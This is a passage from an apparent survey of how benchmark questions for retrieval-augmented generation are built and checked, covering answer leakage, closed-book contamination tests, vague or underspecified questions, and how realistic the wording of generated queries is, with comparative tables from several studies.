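Leakage is common even in the simplest questions. Between 19% and 37% of one-hop candidates failed answer exclusion, although GPT-5 wrote them from a prompt that prohibited revealing the answer. One-hop questions have no intermediate step to give away, so in principle their wording must have contained at least part of the answer.

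Cho and Lee write that the pass rate for answer exclusion falls steadily as hops are added, but their figures show this only for Wikipedia. In the other three collections, the rate rises at two hops and then falls. It is lowest at four hops in every collection, probably because a longer chain has more steps to conceal.

Information equivalence is easy to satisfy with one fact, and at least 97% of one-hop candidates did so. At two hops, about a third of the candidates from the specialised collections failed it. Cho and Lee explain that the model often wrote questions that needed only one of the two facts or brought in a fact from elsewhere.

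They also describe a recovery at three and four hops, which they attribute to more careful writing. The recovery appears in finance and patents, but in the legal collection it comes only at four hops, and in Wikipedia the rate keeps falling. Another possible explanation is that the model writes lists when it has many facts to use. A list easily meets the equivalence rule because each part of the question uses one fact.

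### Questions that are only lists

The question "What is the population of China, and when was the U.S. Constitution ratified?" requires exactly two facts. If those are the two facts provided, it satisfies information equivalence, but it is two questions joined by "and". Cho and Lee use connectivity to rank such questions low. Their judge checks for a natural path from one fact to the next and for a single answer that draws on all of them.

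The same facts can support a list question or a connected one. The answer to "When was Apple founded, and when did the iPhone come out?" is a list of two years. If the question is instead how many years passed between the two events, both years are needed to reach a single answer.

As Cho and Lee admit, RedQA still contains list-like questions, mostly among those with more hops. One 4-hop question about NVIDIA's pay disclosures asks for:

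- the names of the senior executives other than the chief executive
- the main form of equity in their target pay
- the maximum payout on their target-based awards
- how the chief executive's equity differs

A system can find the executives' names without any information about the payout, and it can find the payout without the names. Only the last part relates one fact to another. Cho and Lee suggest using a graph of connected facts to produce more natural chains.

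Sharma and colleagues separate two properties that RARE's hop count combines. Breadth is the number of pieces of evidence a question needs, and depth is the number of times a system must use one piece to find the next. A chain of *b* pieces has a depth of *b* − 1, while a list of any length has a depth of zero. The battery question from the patent collection has a breadth of two and a depth of one. The NVIDIA question has a breadth of four and almost no depth, yet RARE classifies it as a 4-hop question.

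A question can have connectivity without depth. The question about the years between Apple's founding and the iPhone combines two dates into one answer, but it has no depth because a system can look up either date first. A builder who wants to test step-by-step search therefore needs to check for both.

The difference matters when interpreting search results. In the finance collection, the largest search model that Cho and Lee tested found all the evidence for 90.1% of one-hop questions but only 8.5% of four-hop ones. They attribute the drop to near-duplicate documents that fill the top results. List-like questions may also contribute, since a single search has to match four topics that a person would probably ask about separately.

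Shen and colleagues avoid lists by finding the connection before writing the question. Their pipeline picks a bridge entity in one document and searches for a second document that adds something new about it. A model then writes one question whose answer is the bridge entity and another that mentions it, and combines them into a single question that doesn't name the entity. While producing 100 acceptable questions, the pipeline failed 29 times to write the two simpler questions. Suitable pairs of documents are evidently not always easy to find, but a failure at this stage wastes little work.

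### The closed-book test

In a closed-book test, a model answers the question without the supplied text. It may answer correctly because it remembers the fact, because the question's wording reveals the answer, or because it guessed well. The test catches leaks that a judge overlooks, but it doesn't identify which of these explains a correct answer.

People can do a version of this test that shows which hops are unnecessary. *Omanic* (2026) has annotators divide a 4-hop question into its steps and then try to answer it from the final part of the question or from general knowledge. They give the top score of 5 only if every step is necessary.

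*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* uses closed-book tests to compare two ways of making new questions from old ones. In one of them, direct generation, a model sees an example and writes a new question, answer and text. The model's instructions require different entities and facts, and a question that nobody can answer from memory.

The paper's own method, SeedRG, keeps the reasoning of the original item but replaces its names with unfamiliar ones of the same type. For example, in a question about the nationality of a band's lead singer, it replaces "Hurlingham Reggae Band" with "Mellow Vibes Harmony". It makes the same replacements in the answer and the text. A model then tries the new question three times without the text. If any attempt is correct, SeedRG rejects the item and tries other names.

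The table shows how many questions GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without any text. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Source of the questions | Original | Direct generation | SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31–50% | 18–31% | 1–14% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 39–63% | 35–42% | 6–13% |
| QASC (multiple choice) | 75–82% | 32–53% | 14–17% |

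Telling the writing model to avoid familiar facts wasn't enough. Given the example about the reggae band, it once wrote a question about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which a model answered immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher on the directly generated questions from 2WikiMultihopQA than on the originals (42% against 39%).

SeedRG reduced leakage for every model and dataset, though the samples had only 70 to 100 questions. GPT-5's 1.4% leakage on HotpotQA is one question out of 74. Some of the correct answers on QASC are probably lucky guesses.

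A low closed-book score can also mean that a question is nonsensical, so the paper additionally measures how much accuracy improves when the model receives the correct text. This gain was larger with SeedRG than with the original questions in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

However, accuracy with the correct text also fell. With the text, GPT-5 correctly answered 83.8% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43.2% of SeedRG's versions. GPT-5 may have relied partly on memory for the originals, or replacing names may have damaged some items. A builder can't tell which from the scores alone and would need to read a sample of the failures.

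Shen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 questions of each type. On questions with a bridge entity, GPT-4o matched the reference answer exactly 29% of the time without documents and 51% with them. The second figure understates its accuracy, because 18 of the 49 answers that didn't match were correct but worded differently.

On questions that compare two things, GPT-4o scored 69% without documents, while three other models scored between 47% and 50%. Guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so a closed-book score near that level is not evidence of memorization.

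This makes SeedRG's three-attempt rule unsuitable for questions with two options. A model guessing at random has a seven-in-eight chance of being right at least once in three attempts, so the rule would discard seven out of eight good questions. Requiring three correct answers before discarding a question would reduce the loss to one in eight.

### Whether to discard questions a model already knows

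Cho and Lee kept the questions that GPT-5 Mini could answer without documents and reported the results. They also measured how much search results raised its accuracy, averaged over nine search models.

| Collection | Without documents | With search results | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.7% | 80.8% | 7.1 |
| Finance | 42.3% | 55.9% | 13.5 |
| Legal | 26.1% | 45.8% | 19.7 |
| Patents | 25.0% | 58.4% | 33.4 |

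There is a strong case for discarding known questions if the benchmark is supposed to measure search through final answers. A system without search would come within about seven points of the average complete system on Wikipedia, but would be far behind on patents.

But a model doesn't always use its memory when it has documents. Cho and Lee looked at the Wikipedia questions that GPT-5 Mini had answered correctly without documents, but for which the search missed some of the evidence. Given the incomplete documents, the model got only 9.6% of these questions right, because it relied on the documents instead of its memory. In the specialised collections the figure was around 50%. A closed-book score can thus exaggerate how much memory contributes when a model also has documents.

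Discarding questions also makes the benchmark depend on the model used to filter them. On the original 2WikiMultihopQA sample, GPT-5 answered 63% of the questions from memory and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 39%, so filtering with each model would produce different benchmarks. If a builder filters with one model and then compares several, the others may still answer some of the remaining questions from memory and gain an unfair advantage. This problem also affected SeedRG's questions to some extent, perhaps because the pipeline ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the three tested.

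Contamination also grows over time, so a question that passes the closed-book test today may fail it after the next model release. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* calls this "benchmark aging". Discarding every question that a model can answer from memory also leaves a benchmark of obscure facts, even though people often ask about well-known ones.

Replacing names avoids some of these problems, because a builder can produce a fresh version when the old one becomes familiar. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) replaces names in questions from three existing datasets to study how models recognise insufficient or conflicting evidence. The paper presents the resulting test as a diagnostic, not a substitute for evaluation on natural questions. A company testing how well a system searches the company's reports would still need questions with the real names.

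Preventing models from answering from memory can make differences between search methods easier or harder to see. With GPT-5 writing the answers, four search methods scored within 3 points of each other on the original HotpotQA questions and up to 18 points apart on SeedRG's versions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, the spread narrowed from 19 points to 10.

Builders should discard questions whose wording reveals the answer, because that defect will affect every model. If a model answers a question from memory, it is usually better to keep the question and record which model answered it and when. Users can then repeat the closed-book test with a new model and report its scores both on all questions and on those it could not answer in that test.

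## Vague references and missing context

The question "That movie was directed by whom?" makes sense only to someone reading a review of the movie. Language models often write such questions because their prompt includes the source passage. If the passage names Amazon, "the company" is clear within the prompt but unclear in a benchmark that presents the question alone.

Questions written by people can also refer to missing context. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi et al., 2026) audited 14 existing datasets and found questions that no model could answer, however much it knew, because they referred to tables missing from the item.

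Splitting documents into chunks makes the problem worse. A company report may name the company only at the start and use "we" for the next hundred pages, so a chunk from the middle may not contain the name. Each of RARE's atomic facts is supposed to name everything it mentions, yet some of the facts behind its published questions still refer to "our Chief Executive Officer" or "the Company's internal control". The vagueness can therefore be present before the model starts writing a question.

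### Three kinds of missing context

RARE's contextual-independence check covers the first defect in this table, and its question-clarity check covers the other two. The examples come from Cho and Lee.

| Defect | Example | What the reader is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that points to the document | "What climate change effects are mentioned in the second sentence?" | The document |
| A reference without an antecedent | "That movie was directed by whom?" | The film |
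| A comparison without a stated basis | "When was the company more profitable?" | The period to compare with (and the company) |

Deleting a question's reference to its source document often doesn't make the question answerable. For example, removing the opening phrase from "According to the table above, which environmental policy is most effective?" leaves "Which environmental policy is most effective?" A reader can't answer this without the list of policies and the measure of effectiveness that the table supplied.

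A word search can find phrases such as "the table above", but it can't reliably find vague references. "The company" is vague in "When was the company more profitable?" but clear in "the company co-founded by Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak". Multi-hop questions need descriptions like the second one to avoid naming a bridge entity. Benchmark builders therefore use an LLM judge to check whether the rest of the question identifies what the phrase refers to.

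### Answerable but unclear

Answerability and clarity are separate properties. Cho and Lee give "What was the company's revenue growth rate in Q3 2023?" as a good example of answerability. The source chunks contain revenue figures, growth percentages and dates, so the evidence is sufficient, but the question doesn't name the company. Another of their good examples asks when, where and by whom "the company" was founded.

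These examples illustrate only the answerability check. A builder who used that check alone would keep both, though the clarity check should reject them. Conversely, a clearly worded question can ask for something the text doesn't give.

In a reading test, the passage usually shows which company a question is about, but a search system isn't given the passage. RARE's finance collection covers six technology companies, so if a question written from a chunk about Amazon doesn't name the company, a system that finds the figure for Apple would be marked wrong.

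Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2026), in *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval*, looked for this kind of error in ViDoRe, a benchmark for searching page images. They sampled 100 queries for which the expected page was not among a search model's top five results. For 22% of these queries, an LLM judge found that the model had returned something else that answered the query. They attribute this partly to short, unspecific queries, and partly to ViDoRe marking single pages as correct when several pages of a document may contain the answer. They found no such errors in 100 queries from their own benchmark, where queries are longer (34 tokens on average, against 21) and the target is a whole paper.

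### How often RARE's questions fail

The table gives the share of candidate questions that passed each check.

| Check | Collection | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual independence | Finance | 70.8% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Contextual independence | Patents | 68.8% | 80.1% | 93.0% | 88.1% |
| Contextual independence | Legal | 74.9% | 86.9% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
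| Contextual independence | Wikipedia | 94.7% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| Question clarity | Finance | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Question clarity | Patents | 98.1% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Question clarity | Legal | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| Question clarity | Wikipedia | 95.8% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 92.2% |

In the three specialised collections, between a quarter and a third of one-hop questions failed contextual independence. Cho and Lee explain that when the model had only one fact to use, it often asked about the document's structure, as in "What section discusses X?", and such questions are also trivial. When it had several facts to connect, it had to ask about the content.

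Some of the legal failures may be false alarms. A section of the United States Code is part of a document, but it is also a law that people ask about by number. A judge looking for references to document structure could easily mistake the name of a law for one.

Wikipedia shows the opposite trend. Its pass rate falls at every step, and its failure rate rises from 5.3% to 13.8%, although Cho and Lee describe the pass rate as stable. At four hops, Wikipedia has the lowest pass rate of the four collections. Cho and Lee don't explain the fall, but one possibility is that the encyclopedia's short, self-contained articles give the model little structure to ask about at one hop, while linking facts from unrelated articles leads it to write phrases such as "based on the information provided".

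The clarity check rejects far fewer questions, at most 7.8% in any group and usually 1% to 3%.

### Warning the writer and checking without the passage

The easiest precaution is to tell the writing model that readers won't have the source passage. *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Its prompt presents the task as writing an interview test for senior engineers who will not see the passage, and forbids any reference that would make a question unanswerable without it.

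In one study, a model filtered the multiple-choice questions it had produced. It received only the question and its options and was asked, as an expert, "would you need additional context to correctly answer the question?" A separate prompt asked whether exactly one option was correct. Three human experts reviewed each question that passed the filters.

Withholding the passage from the judge is the important part of this design. A judge that can see the passage can work out which company "the company" is, as the writing model could, and may not flag the question for failing to name it. To check answerability, however, the judge must compare the question with the passage. A single prompt for both checks therefore gives the judge too much information for the check on vague references.

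The filter is weaker on multiple-choice tests because the options also supply context. If a question asks about "the protocol" and all four options concern memory caches, a model can guess the subject and report that no context is missing. Removing the options during this check would make it stricter, although some questions legitimately depend on them.

### Rewriting a question to stand alone

Many questions that depend on missing context can be fixed by adding a name or a date, so discarding them all wastes work. Khalighinejad and colleagues instead had GPT-5.2 rewrite them. Their benchmark tests whether a search system can find the one relevant paper among 8,210 scientific papers, and GPT-5.2 had written the original questions from passages, tables and figures in those papers.

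The rewriting prompt has nine conditions:

1. Keep the scientific intent, variables and conditions of the original.
2. Replace references to what is visible with the concept they stand for.
3. Keep undefined symbols as written and do not invent meanings for them.
4. Remove all references to figures, tables and other parts of the document.
5. Make sure a knowledgeable reader could answer without the document.
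6. Keep units, ranges and experimental conditions.
7. Avoid unresolved pronouns and placeholders such as "the parameter", unless the field makes them clear.
8. If there are several questions, keep only one.
9. Write a single concise sentence.

If the model can't meet the conditions, it should return nothing and briefly explain why. Some questions have no self-contained version. For example, when a question depends on a symbol that only one paper defines, the third and fifth conditions conflict because the model may not invent a meaning and a reader can't answer without one.

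The question "Can the top polyhedron be obtained from the cube by a shear?" referred to a figure. GPT-5.2 successfully rewrote it to ask whether an affine shear can turn a cube into an oblique parallelepiped. The new version names the shape instead of giving its position on the page. However, anyone who knows geometry can answer the new question without a paper, and several papers might discuss it. Making sense on its own is therefore not enough for a question in a search test, which must also lead to one document or a known set of documents.

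Another failed rewrite began with a question that asked what one could infer about a parameter's rate of change if the variable on the x-axis represented time. GPT-5.2 replaced "the variable on the x-axis" with "the independent variable" and left the rest almost unchanged. The question no longer mentions a graph, but a reader still doesn't know which parameter it concerns. Khalighinejad and colleagues report that the model often made small changes like this when it should have returned nothing.

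To verify the rewritten questions, GPT-5.2 judged each one without access to the source paper. It was instructed to accept questions that require expert knowledge but reject those that depend on terms defined only in the paper. Human annotators then edited or removed questions that were still unclear, unnatural or unsupported.

| Source of the question | Before verification | After verification | After human review |
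|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 761 | 525 (69%) | 229 |
| Figures | 650 | 159 (24%) | 100 |
| Tables | 2,648 | 280 (11%) | 218 |

The source affects how often a question lacks context. The subject of a sentence in a paper is usually clear from the sentence itself, but the meaning of a table cell depends on its row, column, caption and often the surrounding text. Benchmark builders who want questions about tables should expect to generate many more than they need, or give the model the caption and the paragraphs that discuss the table.

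#### A worked example

Suppose the question about "the company's" growth comes from a chunk stating that Amazon's sales in the third quarter of 2023 rose 13% from a year earlier, to $143.1 billion.

| Version | What is still unclear |
|---|---|
| "What was the company's revenue growth rate in Q3 2023?" | The company and the basis of comparison |
| "What was Amazon's revenue growth rate in Q3 2023?" | Whether growth is measured from the previous quarter or the previous year |
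| "By what percentage did Amazon's sales grow between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023?" | Nothing, if the report gives only one such figure |

The second version names the company but still has two reasonable answers. The third has only one, unless the report also gives a growth rate adjusted for exchange rates, in which case the question would have to specify which rate is meant. Each addition makes the question longer and less like something a person would type, so a builder should stop adding detail once the documents support only one answer.

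If a chunk says "our sales" without naming Amazon, the rewriting model can't get the name from the chunk and may guess it from the figures, which is risky. The benchmark builder should also give the model the document's title, the company's name and the reporting period, and let it return nothing if these don't make the reference clear.

A rewritten question also has to go through the other checks again. Adding "when sales reached $143.1 billion" would identify the quarter but make the passage easy to find by keyword, and adding a company's name could reveal a step of a multi-hop question.

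### Underspecified questions in established benchmarks

Vague questions also occur in tests not written by models. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, looked for them in four widely used benchmarks. The paper's title is a question from one of these, Natural Questions. The question doesn't specify which championship, when, or whether "richest" refers to income, market value or the owner's wealth. The reference answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, perhaps because it interpreted "the championship" as the Championship, the second tier of English football.

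They distinguish four types of underspecification:

| What is missing | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary component | "What's the capital?" does not name a country or region. |
| A single meaning or referent | "The Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team. |
| A perspective or level of detail | A war can "break out" politically or militarily, on different dates. |
| A standard or preference | The "best" smartwatch depends on what the buyer wants. |

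Ten open models were tested on identifying underspecified questions automatically. One test set contained 855 questions that earlier researchers had labelled, about half of them underspecified. The other contained 150 questions that an author trained in linguistics had checked by hand. The best classifier was Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, which was right on 71% of the first set and 77% of the second.

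They then applied it to 3,824 benchmark questions without accompanying passages. It labelled 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, as underspecified, and 53.4%, the highest share, of those from FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored significantly lower on the underspecified questions than on the others in all four benchmarks.

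That difference alone doesn't prove that vagueness caused the errors, because questions that are hard for other reasons may also be more likely to look vague. Huang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and Gemini rewrite the underspecified questions while keeping the reference answers fixed. The rewriting model saw the reference answer and the classifier's explanation of what was missing. It had to keep the question's core intent and add the missing context so that the reference answer would be indisputably correct. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten.

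The classifier labeled 64% to 86% of the rewritten questions as fully specified, depending on the benchmark and the rewriter. The next table shows the answering models' F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
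| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Scores rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA fell slightly. When LLM judges scored the answers by meaning instead of shared words, Gemini improved on TriviaQA too, from 84.3% to 87.6%.

The main objection is that a rewriter who knows the answer can make the question easier as well as clearer. Huang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how many words the questions shared with their answers. They describe the overlap as below 0.1 throughout, on a scale from 0 to 1, but three of their figures are slightly higher. In one set of rewritten Natural Questions, the overlap of single words rose from 0.05 to 0.11. That is still low, so copied words probably explain little of the gain. But a rewriter can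 add a clue without using any word of the answer, and this measure would miss it.

Rewriting can also hide a faulty item. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", but these are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The reference answer is Mendelssohn, and Gemini answered Wagner. A rewriter who knows the reference answer can drop the second title, which removes the ambiguity and also corrects a factual mistake in the question.

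In other cases the classifier's label seems wrong. One FRAMES question is who developed the first effective vaccine against the illness that killed Franz Liszt's father. The classifier labeled it underspecified because historians disagree about the cause of death, but better wording can't remove uncertainty about a fact. Gemini answered Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine, when the reference answer was Almroth Wright, who worked on typhoid. Its error appears to be about the disease, not the meaning of the question.

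Huang and colleagues rightly call their result an upper bound. Models lose some points on these benchmarks because of unclear wording, but the experiment can't separate those points from the ones gained through extra clues and corrected items. They also acknowledge that people did not review all the rewritten questions, some of which may have become trivial.

### Why RARE's judge finds so few unclear questions

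Huang and colleagues found that 16% to 53% of questions were underspecified, while RARE's clarity check rejected between 1% and 8%. Part of the gap is probably due to real differences between the questions. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into a search engine, often only a few words long. GPT-5 wrote RARE's questions from facts that usually name their subjects, under instructions to avoid vague references.

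The two checks also differ in what they cover. RARE's check concerns references and comparisons, so it covers little of the third and fourth types in the list of underspecified questions. Cho and Lee give "What methods are most effective for carbon emission reduction?" as an example of a question that passes contextual independence. It doesn't mention a document, but it also doesn't state a standard for "most effective". Huang and colleagues' prompt asks whether a query is "fully specified" or "underspecified" without defining either term, so the model can label a query underspecified for almost any reason.

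The order of the checks may also matter. If they run in the order Cho and Lee list them, the contextual independence check removes some of the vaguest questions before the clarity check, so the clarity rates would describe only the questions that remain.

Leniency is also part of the explanation, because some questions in the finished benchmark are plainly unclear. One two-hop finance question asks who is responsible for internal control over financial reporting and which executives supervise it, but doesn't name a company. This probably does little harm, since the answer (management, with the chief executive and the chief financial officer) is likely the same for all six companies.

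The same omission does more harm in a three-hop question, which asks for "the attestation provider", the auditing standards and the internal-control framework used in an audit without naming a company. The reference answer to the first part is only "registered public accounting firm", so a strict grader might reject the more informative answer of a system that finds a report and names the actual auditor. One of the supporting facts concerns a single company's controls on 28 January 2024. Other companies' reports contain similar statements about other dates, which RARE would probably treat as different facts. A system that finds one of those could identify the right framework and still get no credit for the search.

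RARE's 92% to 99% is therefore best read as the share of questions without an obvious vague reference. The share that every reader would understand the same way is probably lower, but the other classifier's error rate makes it impossible to say by how much.

### How readers judge the same questions

Careful human authors also leave gaps, and human reviewers don't always agree on where the gaps are. *DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write programs in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from given ones. People wrote all 136 task descriptions and compared them with the reference programs. Three reviewers who were not authors and had not seen the reference programs or their expected outputs then independently assessed 24 of the descriptions.

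All three reviewers judged 11 of the 24 tasks self-contained. For another two, at least one reviewer thought the task required specialist knowledge, but none thought the description left the result open. For each of the remaining 11, at least one reviewer judged the description underdetermined, meaning it allowed more than one result.

The reviewers also received six descriptions from which Li and colleagues had secretly removed a key sentence. Two reviewers identified all six as underdetermined, but the third identified only three, so that reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence that a description is complete. This test measures only missed defects, so it can't show whether the other two reviewers also objected to descriptions that were fine.

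Separating specialist knowledge from missing information is useful for other benchmarks too. An expert can look up what a "reaching definition" is in program analysis, but not which of two meanings the author intended. Li and colleagues added explanatory notes to 15 tasks with unusual vocabulary. They dropped three other tasks because they couldn't make the descriptions precise without giving away the program. Similarly, a rewriting model should return nothing when no good version exists.

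A benchmark builder could easily test an LLM judge by taking questions that people agree are clear, replacing a name with "the company" or removing a date without telling the judge, and counting how many it rejects. Including the unchanged originals would also show how often it rejects clear questions. If the judge misses half of the altered questions, as the third reviewer did, a 99% pass rate is weak evidence that the questions are clear.

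## Fluency and essentiality

A question can have exactly one correct answer and still be worded unnaturally. One of Cho and Lee's examples of poor fluency is "What is the temporal differential calculation when subtracting the institutional establishment year from 1900?" The grammar is correct, and a patient reader can work out that the answer is a number of years, but someone who wanted to know would ask how old the university was in 1900.

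RARE ranks such wording low on fluency, and ranks questions with unneeded words low on essentiality.

### Correct grammar and natural wording

Researchers use "fluency" for two properties. In QGEval, a fluent question is grammatical and coherent. Fu and colleagues told their annotators to give a question 3 points if it had no errors, 2 if it had minor ones, and 1 if the errors made it hard to understand. In RARE, fluency means natural wording, with everyday vocabulary and simple syntax.

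A question can be fluent without being essential, and vice versa. The examples below come from Cho and Lee, from QGEval, and from COVID-QA, a set of questions written by biomedical experts that Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) quote in *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*.

| Question | Grammatical? | Would a person word it this way? |
|---|---|---|
| "When did Marie Curie work at the University of Paris?" | Yes | Yes |
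| The question about the "temporal differential calculation" | Yes | No |
| "What is the transmission of MERS-CoV is defined as?" | No | Yes, an expert did |
| "Who was a Taoist text inscribed with the name of gedei's wife?" | No | No |

Grammar is no longer a useful test of question quality. In QGEval, human-written questions ranked tenth of 15 sources for fluency, behind nine model set-ups. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assessed two ChatGPT-generated datasets for training models to use external tools. They found that virtually every instance they examined was highly fluent, and they dropped fluency from their criteria.

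The same datasets had many other faults. Automatic checks flagged 47.3% of the instructions in ToolBench, the larger dataset, for missing details, unrelated requests or requests that the available tools couldn't meet. One ToolBench instruction asks for classic films for a family movie night and then for the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. Each sentence is good English, but hardly anyone would make both requests at once.

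### How real users word their questions

Natural wording depends on the setting, since people usually speak in sentences but often type only a few words into a search box. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 queries from the logs of a working RAG system with queries written by models. Of the real queries, 21.0% were well-formed sentences, 40.4% were strings of keywords and 8.8% were single words. RARE's fluency judge would probably rank many of the keyword and single-word queries low, because its standard is a conversational question.

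Sample queries written by people can be as unrealistic in length as those written by models. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compares 118,098 queries from models, 1,214 that people wrote for the study, and 15,304 that customers typed into a shopping site. Queries of at most two words made up 47.3% of the customers' set, 0.9% of the models' set, and 0.4% of the set that people wrote for the study.

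The table gives average lengths in words, along with those from the Wikipedia questions that Zhang and colleagues studied.

| Study | Models | People writing for a dataset | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* | 17.6 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| *The Coverage Illusion* | 21.5 | – | 7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18.5 (GPT-4o), 23.6 (Llama 3.1) | 14.0 (TriviaQA), 18.0 (HotpotQA) | – |

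GPT-4o's questions are about as long on average as the human-written questions in HotpotQA, but their lengths vary less, with a standard deviation of 4.4 words against 10.0. A benchmark in which every question has about 18 words leaves out very short questions and rambling ones.

Synthetic queries can match the average length of real ones without matching their form or range of lengths. In *The Coverage Illusion*, one synthetic set of keyword queries from GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 6.5 words per query, close to the 7.0 of real queries. But 94.8% of the synthetic queries were keyword strings, more than twice the share among real queries, and almost none had more than 15 words, compared with 6.6% of real queries. *CASTLE* (2026) compares five ways of generating search queries. One produced a similarly narrow range, with 98.9% of its queries between three and eight words long, while another produced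 queries several sentences long.

Short model-written questions can also be harder to read than human-written ones. *AGENT-CQ* (2024) examines clarifying questions, which a search system asks when a request is vague. The human-written questions averaged 9.7 words and were at an American fifth-grade reading level (about age ten). One GPT method came close to that length but used more complex language, and another averaged 23.5 words at college level. Some openings, such as "What specific", came almost only from models. Benchmark builders can easily search for such phrases, but removing them doesn't make the rest of a question natural.

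### What generated questions ask about

Generated questions also differ from people's questions in content. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections and compared them with a similar number of human questions. Two of the collections, Launchpad and Sales, belong to a software company whose staff had already put questions to internal chatbots.

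In three of the four collections, the generated questions were more specific and technical than the human questions, which were often general or vague. For example, a Launchpad user asked, "What is a query in data connection?" GPT-4o used the Wikipedia pages behind ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, to generate a question about which award Ethan Peck won at a film festival in 2009. One human question in ASQA is how many state parks there are in Virginia.

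The ASQA comparison exaggerates the difference, since its questions were chosen for their ambiguity. The real difference for Launchpad may be larger than it looks, because an expert first removed queries that weren't relevant or sensible.

The exception was SQuAD, where the human questions were also very specific. Crowd workers wrote them from Wikipedia passages and took the answers directly from the text. This suggests that much of the specificity comes from writing with a passage at hand, whether the writer is a person or a model. A user who hasn't read the document doesn't know which details it contains.

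Zhang and colleagues used a model to sort questions into ten types. The table lists three of these types and their share of each dataset.

| Type of question | TriviaQA (human) | HotpotQA (human) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who someone is, or who did something | 34.2% | 39.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| A specific fact or figure | 10.5% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 18.7% |
| A description or explanation | 3.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% | 43.8% |

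The models wrote many descriptive questions even though they were prompted for "short answer questions", and this made the answers longer. Even after Zhang and colleagues shortened GPT-4o's answers as far as they could without lowering their quality ratings, the answers averaged 7.6 words, compared with about 2 for the reference answers in the human datasets. Longer answers are harder to grade because two correct ones may have few words in common.

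However, the comparison doesn't show what real users ask. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz enthusiasts, and HotpotQA's come from paid workers who had to combine several paragraphs. People who use a company's search system may want explanations more often than quiz players do.

### DataMorgana's user and question categories

A log of real queries is the best guide to realistic wording, but a new system doesn't have one. Filice and colleagues designed the tool DataMorgana for this situation. The builder describes the expected users and questions in plain language, and the tool uses these descriptions to vary the questions the model writes.

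The builder first sets up several properties, each with a list of options and a probability for each option. For every new question, DataMorgana picks a document at random, draws one option for each property, and puts the descriptions of those options into the writing prompt. The default settings have five properties:

| Property | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of answer | A short fact, or an open-ended explanation |
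| Premise | None, or a short opening that reveals something about the user |
| Phrasing | A short or long natural question, or a short or long keyword query |
| Vocabulary | Close to the document's wording, or far from it |
| User | An expert or a novice |

These options give 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. DataMorgana draws the options independently, so if a builder wants a quarter of the questions to be about short facts and half to come from experts, one question in eight will be an expert's question about a short fact. It also means that novices use the document's technical vocabulary as often as experts do, which is probably not true of real users.

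To imitate COVID-QA, Filice and colleagues prompted a language model for a mix of factual and open-ended questions, phrased naturally in fewer than ten words, as if by clinical researchers. The model generated questions such as "Is COVID more infectious than MERS?" and "When do RSV infections peak in children?" With a plain prompt and no categories, the same model generated a question about the "specific protective equipment and safety measures" healthcare workers needed when giving COVID-19 patients CT scans.

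DataMorgana's questions also repeat each other less. Filice and colleagues measured the share of questions containing a four-word sequence that also appears in another question. For the coronavirus papers, the share was 92.0% with the plain prompt and 37.2% with DataMorgana. For Wikipedia, it was 53.3% with the plain prompt and 14.0% with DataMorgana.

Varied questions may still be unrealistic. Filice and colleagues didn't calculate these diversity scores for the human questions, so the evidence that the generated questions resemble them is mainly a side-by-side sample. The ten-word limit produces the right sort of question for COVID-QA, but on its own it would make question lengths too uniform for most search systems. The results depend on how well the builder predicts what users will type.

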